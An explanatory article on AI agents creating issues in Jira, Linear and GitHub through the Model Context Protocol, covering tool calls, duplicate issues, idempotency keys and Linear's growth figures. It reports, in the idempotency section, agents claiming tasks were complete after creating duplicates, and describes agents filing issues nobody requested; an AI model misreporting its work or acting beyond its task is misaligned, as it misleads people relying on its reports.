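# AI agents that create issues in project trackers: the tool protocols, the growth and the risks

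## What is an issue tracker, and how did AI agents come to write in it?

An issue tracker, such as Jira, Linear or GitHub Issues, is software that a team uses to list the work it plans to do. Each entry is called an issue (some teams say ticket or work item) and records a bug, a task or a request. For decades people wrote most issues, with some help from simple automatic tools. Since 2025, AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out, have been able to write them too, largely through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. By August 2026, about half of the new issues in one large tracker came from agents or through that protocol.

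### What an issue contains and what it costs

An issue has a title, a description and a few other fields. A good description of a bug includes what went wrong, how to reproduce it and what should have happened instead. The assignee is the person responsible for the work. The priority is how urgent the work is, and the status is whether it is waiting, in progress, finished, or closed without action. Engineers who sort their work by priority and managers who count open bugs before a release rely on these fields being roughly accurate.

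Karri Saarinen, Linear's chief executive, holds that trackers were a tool for handoffs, in which one person writes a ticket, another picks it up, and the team follows its progress (Sawers, 2026, *'Issue tracking is dead'*). Unlike a private note, an issue needs somebody else to read it and decide whether it is valid, how urgent it is and who should handle it, which teams call triage. Even a worthless issue takes up time, because somebody has to read it to find out that it is worthless.

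The time triage takes depends on the project. Linear describes the routine part as finding the right team for each report, looking for related issues and spotting duplicates, and says routing gets harder as a company grows. Linear's *Introducing Loops* lists an engineer's duty to understand and investigate every incoming bug report among the repetitive jobs that need a person. Linear sells software that automates this work, so it has a reason to emphasize the burden, but people who do the work also complain about it. Franck Nijhof leads Home Assistant, a large open-source project, and GitHub quotes him as saying that it has thousands of open issues and that no human can track which problems affect the most users. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows* describes a hypothetical Monday when the person on triage duty has two hours to read, label and answer forty-three new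 issues. That leaves less than three minutes per issue, which is enough to sort a clear report but far too little to check a doubtful one.

### Automatic issues before AI agents

Software has filed issues for a long time. Monitoring tools open an issue when errors in a running program pass some threshold. Dependency tools report when an outside code library that a project relies on is out of date or has a known security hole. Such tools are still used alongside AI agents. Linear (2026), for instance, can create issues from the alerts of Sentry, an error-monitoring service.

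These tools follow fixed rules. A person decides in advance that, say, fifty errors in an hour deserve an issue, and writes the template that the tool will fill in. The same input produces the same issue every time. A bad rule can flood a tracker, but the issues will be recognisable copies of one text, and the team can stop them by changing one setting. The tools' weakness, as Tessl, a company that makes tools for agent developers, points out, is that they cannot adapt beyond the rules they were given. Anything those rules don't cover goes back to a maintainer, the person responsible for the project.

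When a model files issues, it decides whether to file one and what to write, decisions that the author of a rule used to make. In one sample set-up in Linear's *Automations*, an agent determines whether each new issue also needs separate issues for other platforms. A fixed rule could copy every issue to every platform, or copy those with a certain label, but the agent can read the report and judge whether a fault that a customer saw on an iPhone is likely to affect the Android app as well.

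An agent can apply judgement to cases that no rule-writer foresaw, which is its appeal. But nobody can tell from the settings which issues it will create, and a second run on the same input may produce a different issue or none. Each issue is also newly written and usually fluent, so a mistaken one looks much like a sound one, whereas readers can recognise a misfiring rule by its template text.

### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

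An agent is a program that gives an AI model a goal and lets it act through tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it judges the job finished. A chatbot acts as an agent if it posts a bug report to Jira itself, rather than drafting one for somebody to paste in.

A model on its own produces only text, so it uses tool calls to make other software act. A tool call is a structured request that specifies a tool and its arguments. To file an issue, the model calls the tracker's issue-creating tool with a title, a description and perhaps a team or a priority. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result to the model.

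The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by other software. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that the standard was needed because every new data source required its own custom connection. Under the protocol, a service runs a program called a server, which gives the model a list of tools it can call (Willison, 2024, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). GitHub (2025) describes MCP as a standardised way for models to call functions and look up data. Once a tracker has an MCP server, any AI application that supports the protocol can in principle file issues there if a user grants it access, without the two companies building a connector for each other.

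### From a protocol to agents that start on their own

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, along with servers for several popular services, including GitHub. The companies that run the trackers soon released official servers. On 4 April 2025 GitHub published a rewritten version of Anthropic's server, which users ran on their own machines. On 1 May Linear (2025) released a server that it hosted itself, with tools for finding, creating and updating issues, projects and comments. Atlassian, which makes Jira, opened a beta of its hosted server that spring and advertised that users could create Jira work items from Claude, one at a time or in bulk. GitHub (2025) made its own hosted server generally available on 4 September.

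An agent that connects through such a server runs outside the tracker, in someone's chat window or code editor. On 20 May 2025 Linear let agents join a workspace as "first-class users". Each agent has a profile that identifies it as an app, and people can assign issues to it, add it to teams and mention it in comments. One of the first, ChatPRD, writes requirements and manages issues. Atlassian took the same step with Jira on 25 February 2026, when it began an open beta that lets teams assign work to agents and build them into their workflows. By then, nearly a third of the operations that customers' agents performed through MCP created or updated records, according to an Atlassian figure reported by TechInformed.

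The other development of 2026 was new ways to start an agent. GitHub (2026) released a technical preview of Agentic Workflows on 13 February and a public preview on 11 June. A maintainer describes a job in plain language in a file, and a coding agent carries it out on a schedule or when an event occurs in the project. In March, Linear (2026) introduced automations that run when an issue enters triage. In July it added loops, which Linear's *Introducing Loops* (2026) presents as a way for its agent to take on recurring work, on a schedule or in response to an event. One suggested use is creating follow-up work from meeting transcripts and incident reports. Linear has since renamed loops "automations", and by December an emoji reaction in the chat program Slack or a signal from an outside service could also start one.

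In September 2026 Atlassian announced a feature that uses agents to turn Jira backlogs into pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review (Woollacott, 2026, *Atlassian introduces 'always-on' capabilities for agentic development workflows*). An issue used to be a request from one person to another, but now one agent can write it and another can act on it.

Saarinen has concluded from these changes that issue tracking is "dead", though he does not expect issues themselves to disappear. In the model that Sawers describes, agents create or update issues as needed from conversations, customer feedback and code changes. That would save people from writing tickets, but it would help less with deciding which tickets deserve attention, unless agents take over that part too.

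### Three ways an agent comes to file an issue

These trackers differ in many details, but when judging an issue created by an agent, whether a person asked for it matters more than which tracker it is in.

A *requested issue* is one that an agent files because a person told it to. Theo Windebank, a software engineer at the start-up Gradient Labs, described an example to Orosz and Nilsson (2025), in *Building MCP servers in the real world*. His colleagues tested a new feature and entered their findings in a shared database. Windebank had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, group the findings by underlying problem, revised the grouping by hand, and then used Linear's MCP server to create a project with tickets based on the result. He said the agent often got the arguments of its tool calls wrong, then corrected them and tried again. Windebank had worked through the material himself before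 any ticket existed, but other requests leave far more for the agent to decide. Someone in Slack who tells Linear's agent to "make issues based on the discussion here" doesn't know how many issues there will be or what they will say.

An *unrequested issue* is one that an agent decides to file while doing another task that a person gave it. In April 2026 OpenAI described this behaviour in Symphony, its design for a system that hands tickets to coding agents and lets them work without constant supervision. The agents often notice something outside the scope of their task, such as slow code or a better way to organise the program, and file a new issue for people to evaluate later. Symphony also produces requested issues, since an engineer may ask an agent to write a plan and break it into a tree of smaller tasks. InfoQ (2026) reports that in both cases a developer remains responsible for reviewing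 the new issues before Symphony assigns them to agents. OpenAI's engineers found that a code change felt much less demanding once they no longer had to steer it themselves. People still have to review what the agents propose, and new proposals can arrive at any hour.

A *triggered issue* is one that an agent files in a run started by a schedule or an event, with no person asking at that moment. GitHub's introductory example is a daily status report. The maintainer writes a short file that sets the schedule to daily, gives the agent permission to read the project, and allows it to create an issue whose title begins with "[repo status]". The file also tells the agent, in ordinary English, to cover recent activity, progress and next steps, and to be concise. Every day the agent posts its report as a new issue. GitHub's sample report, dated 9 February 2026, counted 190 issues opened and 100 closed.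 The reports continue until somebody turns them off, even if the person who set them up has left the team or stopped reading them.

The last two kinds differ in how the run began. If the agent that writes the daily report also had permission to file bugs and found a security hole, its issue would count as triggered because no person started that run, even though the instructions didn't mention security. An unrequested issue always comes from a run in which somebody gave the agent a task. That person is probably waiting for the result, and is at least in a position to notice what else the agent did.

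Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug in the checkout. The agent fixes it and runs the shop's tests. The checkout tests pass, but an unrelated test of the product search fails. The agent files an issue with a title, a short description and a priority it chose itself, rather than ignoring the failure, mentioning it to the developer at the end or trying to repair the search. A conscientious colleague might have done the same, and the developer may be grateful. But the developer asked only for a working checkout and has not read the issue, which is now in the search team's list. Someone on that team, who has never heard of the checkout repair, will have to find out whether the search is broken, the test is out of date, or the test failed only on the machine the agent was using.

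## How does the Model Context Protocol turn a model's decision into an issue?

The developer at the online shop asked for a working checkout, and the agent also filed an issue about a failing search test. Several programs exchanged messages to turn the model's decision into a new entry in the search team's list. In MCP, the host is the AI application (here a code editor with a built-in agent), and the client is the part of the host that connects to one service. The host recognises a tool call in the model's output, the client sends the call to the server, and the server passes it to the tracker in the tracker's own format.

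The current rules for these messages come from the specification that MCP's maintainers published on 28 July 2026, the protocol's fifth according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### Permission to use the tracker

Before the agent can file an issue, its host normally needs a credential for the tracker. Authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, which also state that a server running on the developer's own machine should take its credentials from that machine's settings.

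MCP servers that tracker companies host on the web generally use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one website access to an account on another. Under the previous revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), an authorization server interacts with the user and issues access tokens. The client includes a token in the requests it makes on the account owner's behalf, and the MCP server accepts them.

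The client first reads the MCP server's metadata to find which authorization server to use. The Model Context Protocol (2026) authorization rules require servers to publish this metadata. The client then identifies itself, preferably with the web address of a document that describes it. An older method, in which the client registers on the spot, still works, but the July revision deprecates it. Next, the developer's browser opens a page where the developer signs in and agrees to let the editor use the tracker. The authorization server sends back a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client attaches this token to every request from then on.

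The July revision added a check to this exchange. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one could try to obtain a code that another issued. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, clients must now validate the issuer's identity whenever the response includes it.

The developer may sign in only once, weeks before the checkout repair, and agrees to give the agent access rather than to any particular issue. The token covers any issue the agent later files within the scope the developer granted. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency warned that many implementations omit authentication entirely and that the protocol sets no rules for refreshing, revoking or reusing tokens. The protocol's July revision made the sign-in safer but left authorization optional.

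### From the tool list to a new issue

The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. The schema lists the tool's arguments, their types and which ones are required. Suppose the shop's tracker offers a tool named `create_issue`, with the description "Create an issue for a team". Its schema requires a team and a title, and allows a description and a priority from 1 (urgent) to 4 (low). The Model Context Protocol specification lets the list depend on the token, so a server can omit `create_issue` for an agent with read-only permission.

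The host gives the model these definitions along with the developer's request and the test output. MCP's designers meant tools to be "model-controlled", meaning the model can choose and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. This model has a test failure that lies outside its task and a tool whose description fits, so it can file an issue even though nobody told it to.

The wording of that description can therefore affect whether a model selects the tool. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites work by Faghih and colleagues in which edits to tool descriptions and to the order of the tool list changed which tools models selected. A company that described its tool as suited to "any problem you notice" would probably receive more unrequested issues than one that wrote "use when the user asks to report a bug".

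Once the model has chosen, the client sends a message like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_issue",
    "arguments": {
      "team": "Search",
      "title": "Product search test fails for accented words",
      "description": "The test expects 12 results for 'café' and gets 0.",
      "priority": 2
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
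      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleEditor", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplies only the tool's name and the arguments, and the client adds the rest. The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, the general message format that MCP builds on. The client uses `id` to match the reply to the request. `method` marks the message as a tool call, `name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` holds the content of the new issue. `_meta` contains the protocol version, the application's name and version, and the optional features the client supports. This client supports elicitation, so it can pass a server's question to the user.

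None of these fields records why the agent sent the message. The JSON can be the same whether the issue was requested, unrequested or triggered, and `clientInfo` identifies the editor, not the developer or the task. To treat the three kinds of issue differently, a tracker has to get that information some other way.

When the client connects over the web, it also copies part of the message into the HTTP request's headers. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification that covers web connections, requires one header for the method and another for the tool's name. A company's gateway can then count or block calls to `create_issue` without reading the message body. A server that does read the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it, which stops a client from labelling a write as a harmless search.

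The server now checks the arguments, looks up the tracker's internal identifier for the search team, and calls the tracker's programming interface (API), the same one that other software uses. The tracker stores the issue and returns its number. The server then sends the host a result with the type `complete`, an error flag set to false, and a line of text such as "Created SEARCH-412". The host passes the result to the model, which resumes its work on the checkout. The model may mention SEARCH-412 in its closing message to the developer, but the protocol does not require it to.

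### The tools of GitHub, Jira and Linear

Real tools follow this pattern but have different requirements. The table describes the tools that the three companies offered at the end of 2025. Servers change their tools often, but the reply to `tools/list` always gives the current ones.

| Tracker | Tool | Needed for a new issue | How the call picks the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | `issue_write` | `method`, `owner`, `repo`, `title` | Account name and repository name |
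| Jira | `createJiraIssue` | `cloudId`, `projectKey`, `issueTypeName`, `summary` | Identifier of the Jira site, then the project's key |
| Linear | `create_issue` | `title`, `team` | Team; a project is optional |

An agent working in a GitHub repository usually has the owner and the name, because they are part of the repository's address. Jira takes more preparation. The agent may need separate calls to find the site's identifier, the project's key and the issue types the project allows, and a Jira administrator can make more fields compulsory. Linear needs only a team, so the call is simple, but the issue goes to that team's triage list. An agent that has been working on the checkout code may not have the information to identify the team that owns search.

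All three tools accept an issue without a description, so a call with the title "Search is broken" and no further detail is valid. Their servers can check that the repository, project or team exists, that the token allows writing there and that values have the right type. They can't check whether the reported fault exists, so they also accept a long, well-organised description of one that doesn't.

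In October 2025, GitHub merged its separate tools for creating and updating issues into `issue_write`, which has a `method` argument that specifies which action to take. The merger shortens the list of tools that the model has to read, but it has two drawbacks. An update needs no new title, so the schema can't simply mark the title as required, and the server has to check for it after the call arrives. A gateway that reads only the tool's name also can't distinguish a new issue from an edit. Under the July specification, a server can fix this second problem by having the client copy a chosen argument, such as `method`, into a separate header.

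### What the July 2026 revision changed

Until July, a client and a server began with a handshake to agree on the protocol version and their capabilities, and the server could then assign a session for later requests to refer to. The release announced in Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, as the `_meta` field in the example shows, so any copy of the server can answer any request. A company that runs several copies of its server no longer needs to send all of a user's requests to the same machine or share session records among the copies.

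Sessions had also been unreliable because applications opened and closed them at very different times, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal to remove them. Some applications opened a new session for each tool call, so anything the server had stored was gone by the next call, while others shared one session among all the conversations in a window.

The change makes little difference for a single new issue, since one call was always enough. It matters more when an agent files a plan with a parent issue and a dozen subtasks. The server must not rely on stored state from earlier calls, so it returns the parent's identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument with each subtask. This keeps the identifier visible in the model's context, which the maintainers found to work better than hidden session state. But if the model copies the wrong identifier, the subtasks end up under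 somebody else's issue, and the server will detect the mistake only if the token doesn't permit writing there.

The revision also changed how a server gets more information in the middle of a call. Suppose the agent had left out the team. The server could return an error or a result of the type `input_required`, which pauses the call and contains a question for the developer ("Which team owns product search?") and the expected format of the answer. The client shows the developer the question, then sends the original call again with the answer and a new `id`. The server need not store anything in the meantime, because it can put its intermediate results in a field named `requestState`, which the client returns unchanged.

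Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes this pattern, which replaces one where servers sent their own requests to the client. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post, servers may now ask questions only while handling a client's request, so every question traces back to something the user or the user's agent started. The pattern works only if the client supports it and someone is there to answer. An agent that runs on a schedule overnight may have no one to show the question to. A server must not assume that the client will ever come back.

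Because `requestState` passes through the client, the server has to assume an attacker may have altered it. The rules recommend including a signature, a short expiry time and the user's identity. Even then, the same state can arrive twice, and the protocol leaves it to the server to enforce single use. To avoid duplicate issues, the server should get the answer it needs before creating the issue and make sure the same answer can't create a second one.

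### Why errors go back to the model

MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself is faulty, for instance because it names a tool that doesn't exist. The server returns a numeric code and a short message, such as -32602 and "Unknown tool: invalid_tool_name" in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*. A tool execution error means the server could parse the call but not carry it out. The server then returns an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true and a text explanation.

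If the agent had written "Serach" as the team, a well-designed server would return a tool execution error with the text "No team named 'Serach'. Available teams: Checkout, Search, Mobile." The model can then correct the spelling and call the tool again, which is the loop Windebank saw at Gradient Labs. For this reason, the specification recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model. Passing on protocol errors is optional because the model is less likely to fix them.

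Retrying after an error is safe as long as the error means that no issue was created. A message such as "No team named 'Serach'" makes that clear. A timeout or a general server error doesn't, because the tracker may have stored the issue before the response failed. The model receives these as failures too, so it may try again and create a duplicate issue.

### How one decision becomes two issues

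An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an issue's priority to "high" is idempotent, but creating an issue is not, because every successful call adds another one.

If the connection drops after the tracker stores SEARCH-412 but before the reply reaches the editor, the client has no record that the issue was created. If it sends the call again, the tracker creates SEARCH-413 with the same title and description, and the search team has two issues to triage.

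The July revision removed one protection against this. Earlier versions let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the list of differences from the previous revision, states that a broken stream now loses the request, and the client must issue it again as a new request with a new `id`. Since the `id` has to change, the server can't use it to recognise the repeat. The server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but that doesn't remove an issue it has already created.

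The agent can avoid creating a duplicate by listing the newest issues before it retries. If it finds SEARCH-412, it moves on. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works. It connected nine models to six simulated services, including a ticket system, and made chosen requests fail in different ways. When the service had carried out a request and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked before retrying and created a duplicate in 0.5 per cent of episodes. Two weaker models created one in 18 per cent.

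Checking for the record before retrying fails if the service hasn't yet processed the first request. In another of Li's conditions, the client's call timed out but the service carried it out 90 seconds later. An agent that checked immediately found nothing, tried again and ended up with two records. This happened to the strongest models in 56 per cent of episodes. In a further condition, the network delivered a single request twice. The agent saw no error, and the strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74 per cent of episodes.

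Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests unless the delay has a known limit. Until a late request arrives, the tracker looks the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually retries lost requests will therefore also retry a late one if the delay is long enough. Waiting longer helps only when delays are short. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16 per cent of episodes.

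These rates combine results from all six services, not just ticketing. Li caused every failure on purpose, so the rates measure the chance of a duplicate after a fault, not how often faults occur. Each task also ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, which real instructions rarely contain. When Li removed that sentence, the strongest models did no worse, but the weaker and faster ones created markedly more duplicates.

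Li's ticket service has a list of recent tickets that is always current and a search function that, like many real search indexes, lags behind, in this case by two minutes. An agent that searches for the title of its ticket and finds nothing therefore can't be sure that the ticket wasn't created. Across the services, agents that checked through a lagging function before resending a call whose reply had been lost created duplicates in 13.4 per cent of cases, against 0.8 per cent for those that used a current one.

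The established solution is an idempotency key, which payment companies use. The caller creates a unique string for the operation and sends it with every attempt. The server stores the key with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored outcome without repeating the operation. When Li let every service accept such keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated under the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key the first time or created a new one for the retry.

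That weakness suggests that the model should not handle the key. Liu and colleagues tested whether models reuse the right key in four simulated tasks, one of which was creating an issue. Each model saw a valid key and, in some versions, a second key that was useless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the other as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other models from the same family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, and a confusing second key may be rare in practice. Still, ordinary software in the host is a better place for the key, because a label doesn't affect how it stores a string.

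MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key. The NSA observed in May that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency and leaves it to the layers underneath, although JSON-RPC has no such feature either. In March a developer had proposed adding a field (MarlzRana (2026), in *wip*). A maintainer closed the proposal the same day, saying that the software libraries can't add fields that the specification lacks. He said the maintainers had deferred idempotency keys to a later proposal, which nobody had yet filed. The July list of changes doesn't include a field for them.

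A server can add the protection on its own by making the key an ordinary argument of its tool. *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) gives working code for a server that does this with datasets. The server stores the new record and the reply in one database transaction, so neither can exist without the other. If a key is reused, the server returns the stored reply when the input is the same and an error when it differs. Munjal's slides for an MCP developers' conference state the general rule that idempotency doesn't exist unless the server enforces it.

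Saving the issue and the key in one transaction is easiest for a tracker company that runs both the server and the database behind it. An independent developer who wraps somebody else's tracker can't do this, because the issue is in another company's database. If that company's API doesn't accept keys, there is still a brief period when the issue exists but the wrapper has no record of it.

The next best option is then to check for the intended effect before allowing a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that does this, and reports significantly fewer duplicates with about the same rate of completed tasks. The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking, so the test probably overstates the wrapper's benefit. The wrapper also computes its keys partly from the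 current block of time, so a retry just after a block ends gets a different key.

The agent's own report can't replace any of this. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes in which they had created a duplicate. Keys catch only duplicates that arise when one decision takes effect twice. If two agents run the same tests and each decides to report the search failure, they send different keys, and the tracker rightly treats the calls as separate. Only triage, by a person or by software that compares the content, will merge those two issues.

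### Other ways to reach the tracker

An agent doesn't need MCP to create an issue. A developer can write a short program that calls the tracker's API directly and offer it to the model as a tool. For a company with one agent and one tracker, this is often the simpler choice. The developer decides which fields the model may fill in, can fix the project in the code, and can add an idempotency key or a duplicate check without waiting for anyone else. Adding a second tracker or agent makes more work, because each combination needs its own code and somebody has to maintain it. MCP was designed to remove that repeated work.

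Most coding agents can also create issues without MCP, because they can already run commands on the developer's machine. GitHub's command-line program creates an issue with `gh issue create`, followed by a title and a body. Models have seen many such commands in training and can combine them with others, and the host doesn't have to load tool definitions before the work starts. But a command line lets the agent do far more than file issues, and GitHub's program uses whatever login the developer has stored on the machine. A rule that allows reading issues but not creating them has to match the text of the command, whereas an MCP server can leave out the tool for creating them.

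Direct API calls and commands can also create duplicate issues. If the reply gets lost, it's unclear whether the issue was created, and only an idempotency key that the tracker accepts or a check against current data reduces the risk of creating it twice.

Other protocols connect agents to each other. The best known, Agent2Agent, lets one agent hand a task to another and follow its progress. Google introduced it in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. A coding agent could use it to report the failing search test to a tracker's own agent, which would decide whether to create an issue and what to write in it. This could improve the result if the second agent has access to the team's existing issues. It also puts another model's judgement between the developer and the tracker, and some program still has to call an API or an MCP tool to create the issue.

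MCP's main advantage over all of these is that so many products support it. A tracker company that publishes one MCP server can expect most popular agents to be able to connect to it. According to the release announcement, the main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Automated builds account for many downloads of any such library, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use the protocol.

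### Who governs the protocol

Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic had set up the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes guidance, such as *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), and runs conferences, while the project's maintainers decide what goes into the specification.

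Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which remains a draft until one of the project's working groups agrees to sponsor it. The July revision also introduced a policy that requires maintainers to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it.

This process protects companies that build on MCP from sudden changes, but it can also leave known gaps unfixed for a long time. The maintainers had assigned idempotency keys to the working group on transports by November 2025, but the July specification did not include them. The foundation also does not control how trackers use the protocol. GitHub, Atlassian and Linear each decide which tools to offer, which fields to require and whether a repeated call creates a second issue.

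## How many issues do agents now create?

In the week beginning 3 August 2026, agents and MCP connections created 2.435 million issues in Linear, and people and integrations created 2.481 million. The agents' share was 49.5 per cent, up from 4.3 per cent in the same week of 2025. These counts come from Linear's *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026), which gives both totals weekly from June 2024, to the nearest thousand. They cover only paid Linear workspaces, so they leave out Linear's free users and teams that use other trackers.

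| Week beginning | Agents and MCP | People and integrations | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | under 500 | 654,000 | under 0.1% |
| 4 August 2025 | 52,000 | 1,171,000 | 4.3% |
| 5 January 2026 | 206,000 | 1,601,000 | 11.4% |
| 6 April 2026 | 1,038,000 | 2,063,000 | 33.5% |
| 6 July 2026 | 2,078,000 | 2,532,000 | 45.1% |
| 3 August 2026 | 2,435,000 | 2,481,000 | 49.5% |

### How fast the number is growing

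The number of issues agents created each week grew 47-fold in the year to August 2026, and most of the increase came after New Year. It grew 11.8-fold in the 30 weeks from 5 January to 3 August, doubling about every 8 weeks on average.

The weekly count doubled about every 6 weeks until 6 April and about every 14 weeks after that. But its average weekly increase went up, from 64,000 before that date to 82,000 afterwards. Since the spring, growth has looked more like a straight line than a steady exponential, so projecting the doubling rate of early 2026 forward will give numbers that are far too high.

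Linear expects agents to soon create more issues than people and integrations combined. Agents came closest in the week of 27 July, when they fell 9,000 issues short. Their share slipped slightly the next week, the last in the series. In *Sharing Linear's growth with the people building it*, on 26 August, Saarinen put the share at 50 per cent, up from 3 per cent a year before. The weekly series gives 3.7 per cent for the last week of August 2025, so he may have rounded down or used a slightly different measure.

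### More customers, and more issues for each

Agents have not replaced the other sources of issues. The number created by people and integrations also rose over the year, by 112 per cent, which accounted for about a third of the total increase.

One reason is that Linear has many more customers. It had 15,000 paying customers in June 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Linear raises $82M Series C at $1.25B valuation with 15,000 customers* (2025), and more than 40,000 companies in August 2026, according to Saarinen. Dividing the weekly counts by these numbers gives a rough average per customer. In June 2025, that was about 72 new issues a week from people and integrations and one from agents. By August 2026, it was about 62 from people and integrations and 61 from agents.

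On this estimate, the average customer's total rose from 73 issues a week to 123, and agents account for all of the increase. The number written by people fell from 72 to 62, which might be because agents now file some issues that people would once have written, or equally because the newer customers are smaller companies with less work to track. The estimate is rough, because the customer numbers are round and one company can have several workspaces. It shows only that growth in Linear's business explains a large part of the rise in the totals and cannot explain the rise in the agents' share.

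The average is also a poor guide to what a typical team does. If nine companies each created 100 issues a week without agents, and a tenth company's agents created 900, agents would account for half of all the issues. Linear doesn't publish the distribution across companies. Saarinen reports that 95 per cent of paid workspaces have agents installed, but SaaStr, a blog for founders of software companies, points out that installing an agent is not the same as using it. SaaStr also notes that Linear's customers include OpenAI, Cursor and Cognition, which build agents and probably use them more than most companies do.

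A minority of Linear's users could be responsible for most of the agents' issues, but the company's figures may undercount the people who use AI. In June 2026, 30 per cent of engineers and 34 per cent of people in product roles had used Linear's AI features in the previous 30 days, while agents created 40 to 43 per cent of each week's issues. Linear counts a user as active on AI after a chat in its app or in Slack, or after an agent session, and its definition doesn't mention MCP. An engineer who files every issue from a code editor through Linear's MCP server may therefore not count as an AI user.

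### What "created by an agent" includes

Linear labels the first column "Agents & MCP" and describes its contents as issues that AI "authors". Saarinen attributes them simply to agents. The report's appendix defines neither column. It defines "agent issue" as handing an issue to an agent or starting a session with one, regardless of who created the issue.

The label suggests that Linear sorts issues by how they entered the tracker. If so, the columns don't cleanly separate AI's work from people's. An issue that Claude files through MCP would count as an agent's, even if a manager dictated the title and description word for word. If a chatbot writes the whole report and the manager pastes it into Linear's form, the issue presumably counts as a person's.

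The second column also contains a lot of automatic work. Langfuse, a software company that publishes its rules for using Linear, says most of its work "arrives rather than being typed in". Issues from its public GitHub project appear automatically in the engineering team's list, and customers' reports come in through a support tool. If somebody's agent files a bug in that GitHub project, the copy in Linear probably counts as coming from an integration. Langfuse also lets agents write to Linear directly, so similar reports could end up in either column.

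The early data also suggest that the first column is broader than its label. They show about 1,000 issues in some weeks of July 2024, four months before Anthropic released MCP and ten months before Linear allowed agents as users. Some other kind of software must have created these issues, perhaps applications that Linear later reclassified as agents.

The agents' column mixes requested, unrequested and triggered issues, which is its biggest limitation for anyone worried about work that nobody asked for. Linear's own agent can produce at least two of these kinds, because a user can ask it in a chat to create issues and it can also run inside triage automations. An engineer who asks for twelve subtasks and an automation that files twelve bugs overnight each add twelve to the same column.

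Linear could probably separate the issues a person requested from the rest for its own agent, since its software must track whether a chat or an automation started the run. Issues that arrive through MCP are harder to sort, because a tool call has no field for why it was made. Neither Linear nor Atlassian has published such a breakdown. The 2.435 million issues could include a few thousand that no person requested, or well over a million.

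Holiday weeks give weak evidence about whether fixed schedules produce most of the agents' issues. If they do, the number of those issues should hardly change when people are away. In the week of 22 December 2025, issues from agents fell by 25 per cent from the week before, and issues from people and integrations fell by 48 per cent. In the week of 25 May 2026, which began with a public holiday in the United States and Britain, agents' issues fell by 8 per cent and the others by 6 per cent. In the week before the Fourth of July, agents' issues rose by 4 per cent, while the others fell by about the same percentage.

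Agents generally file fewer issues when people are on holiday, which suggests that many of those issues depend on somebody being at work. But people may not have requested those issues directly. An agent triggered by customer complaints or by a colleague's emoji in Slack will also run less often at Christmas, and a scheduled agent can be set to skip days off.

### What has happened to people's time

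Linear measured the average time users spent creating and triaging issues in June 2025 and June 2026. People might spend longer on triage if agents were flooding teams with issues.

| Role | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 24 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Product | 38 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Design | 22 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Sales and marketing | 27 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Founders | 40 minutes | 57 minutes |

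These are minutes per user per month. Engineers' time rose by about 17 per cent but is still only about seven minutes a week. Founders' time rose most, though Linear cautions that they are a smaller group whose figures vary more. Product managers, who in many companies do much of the sorting, spent a minute less.

This is a correlation between two months a year apart, and agents weren't the only thing that changed between them. Linear gained thousands of customers, whose staff may work differently, and added features that could keep people in the app longer. Linear says some of its charts include only users who were active in both periods, but doesn't say whether this is one of them. There is also no comparison group of teams that kept agents out of their trackers to show how engineers' time would have changed without them.

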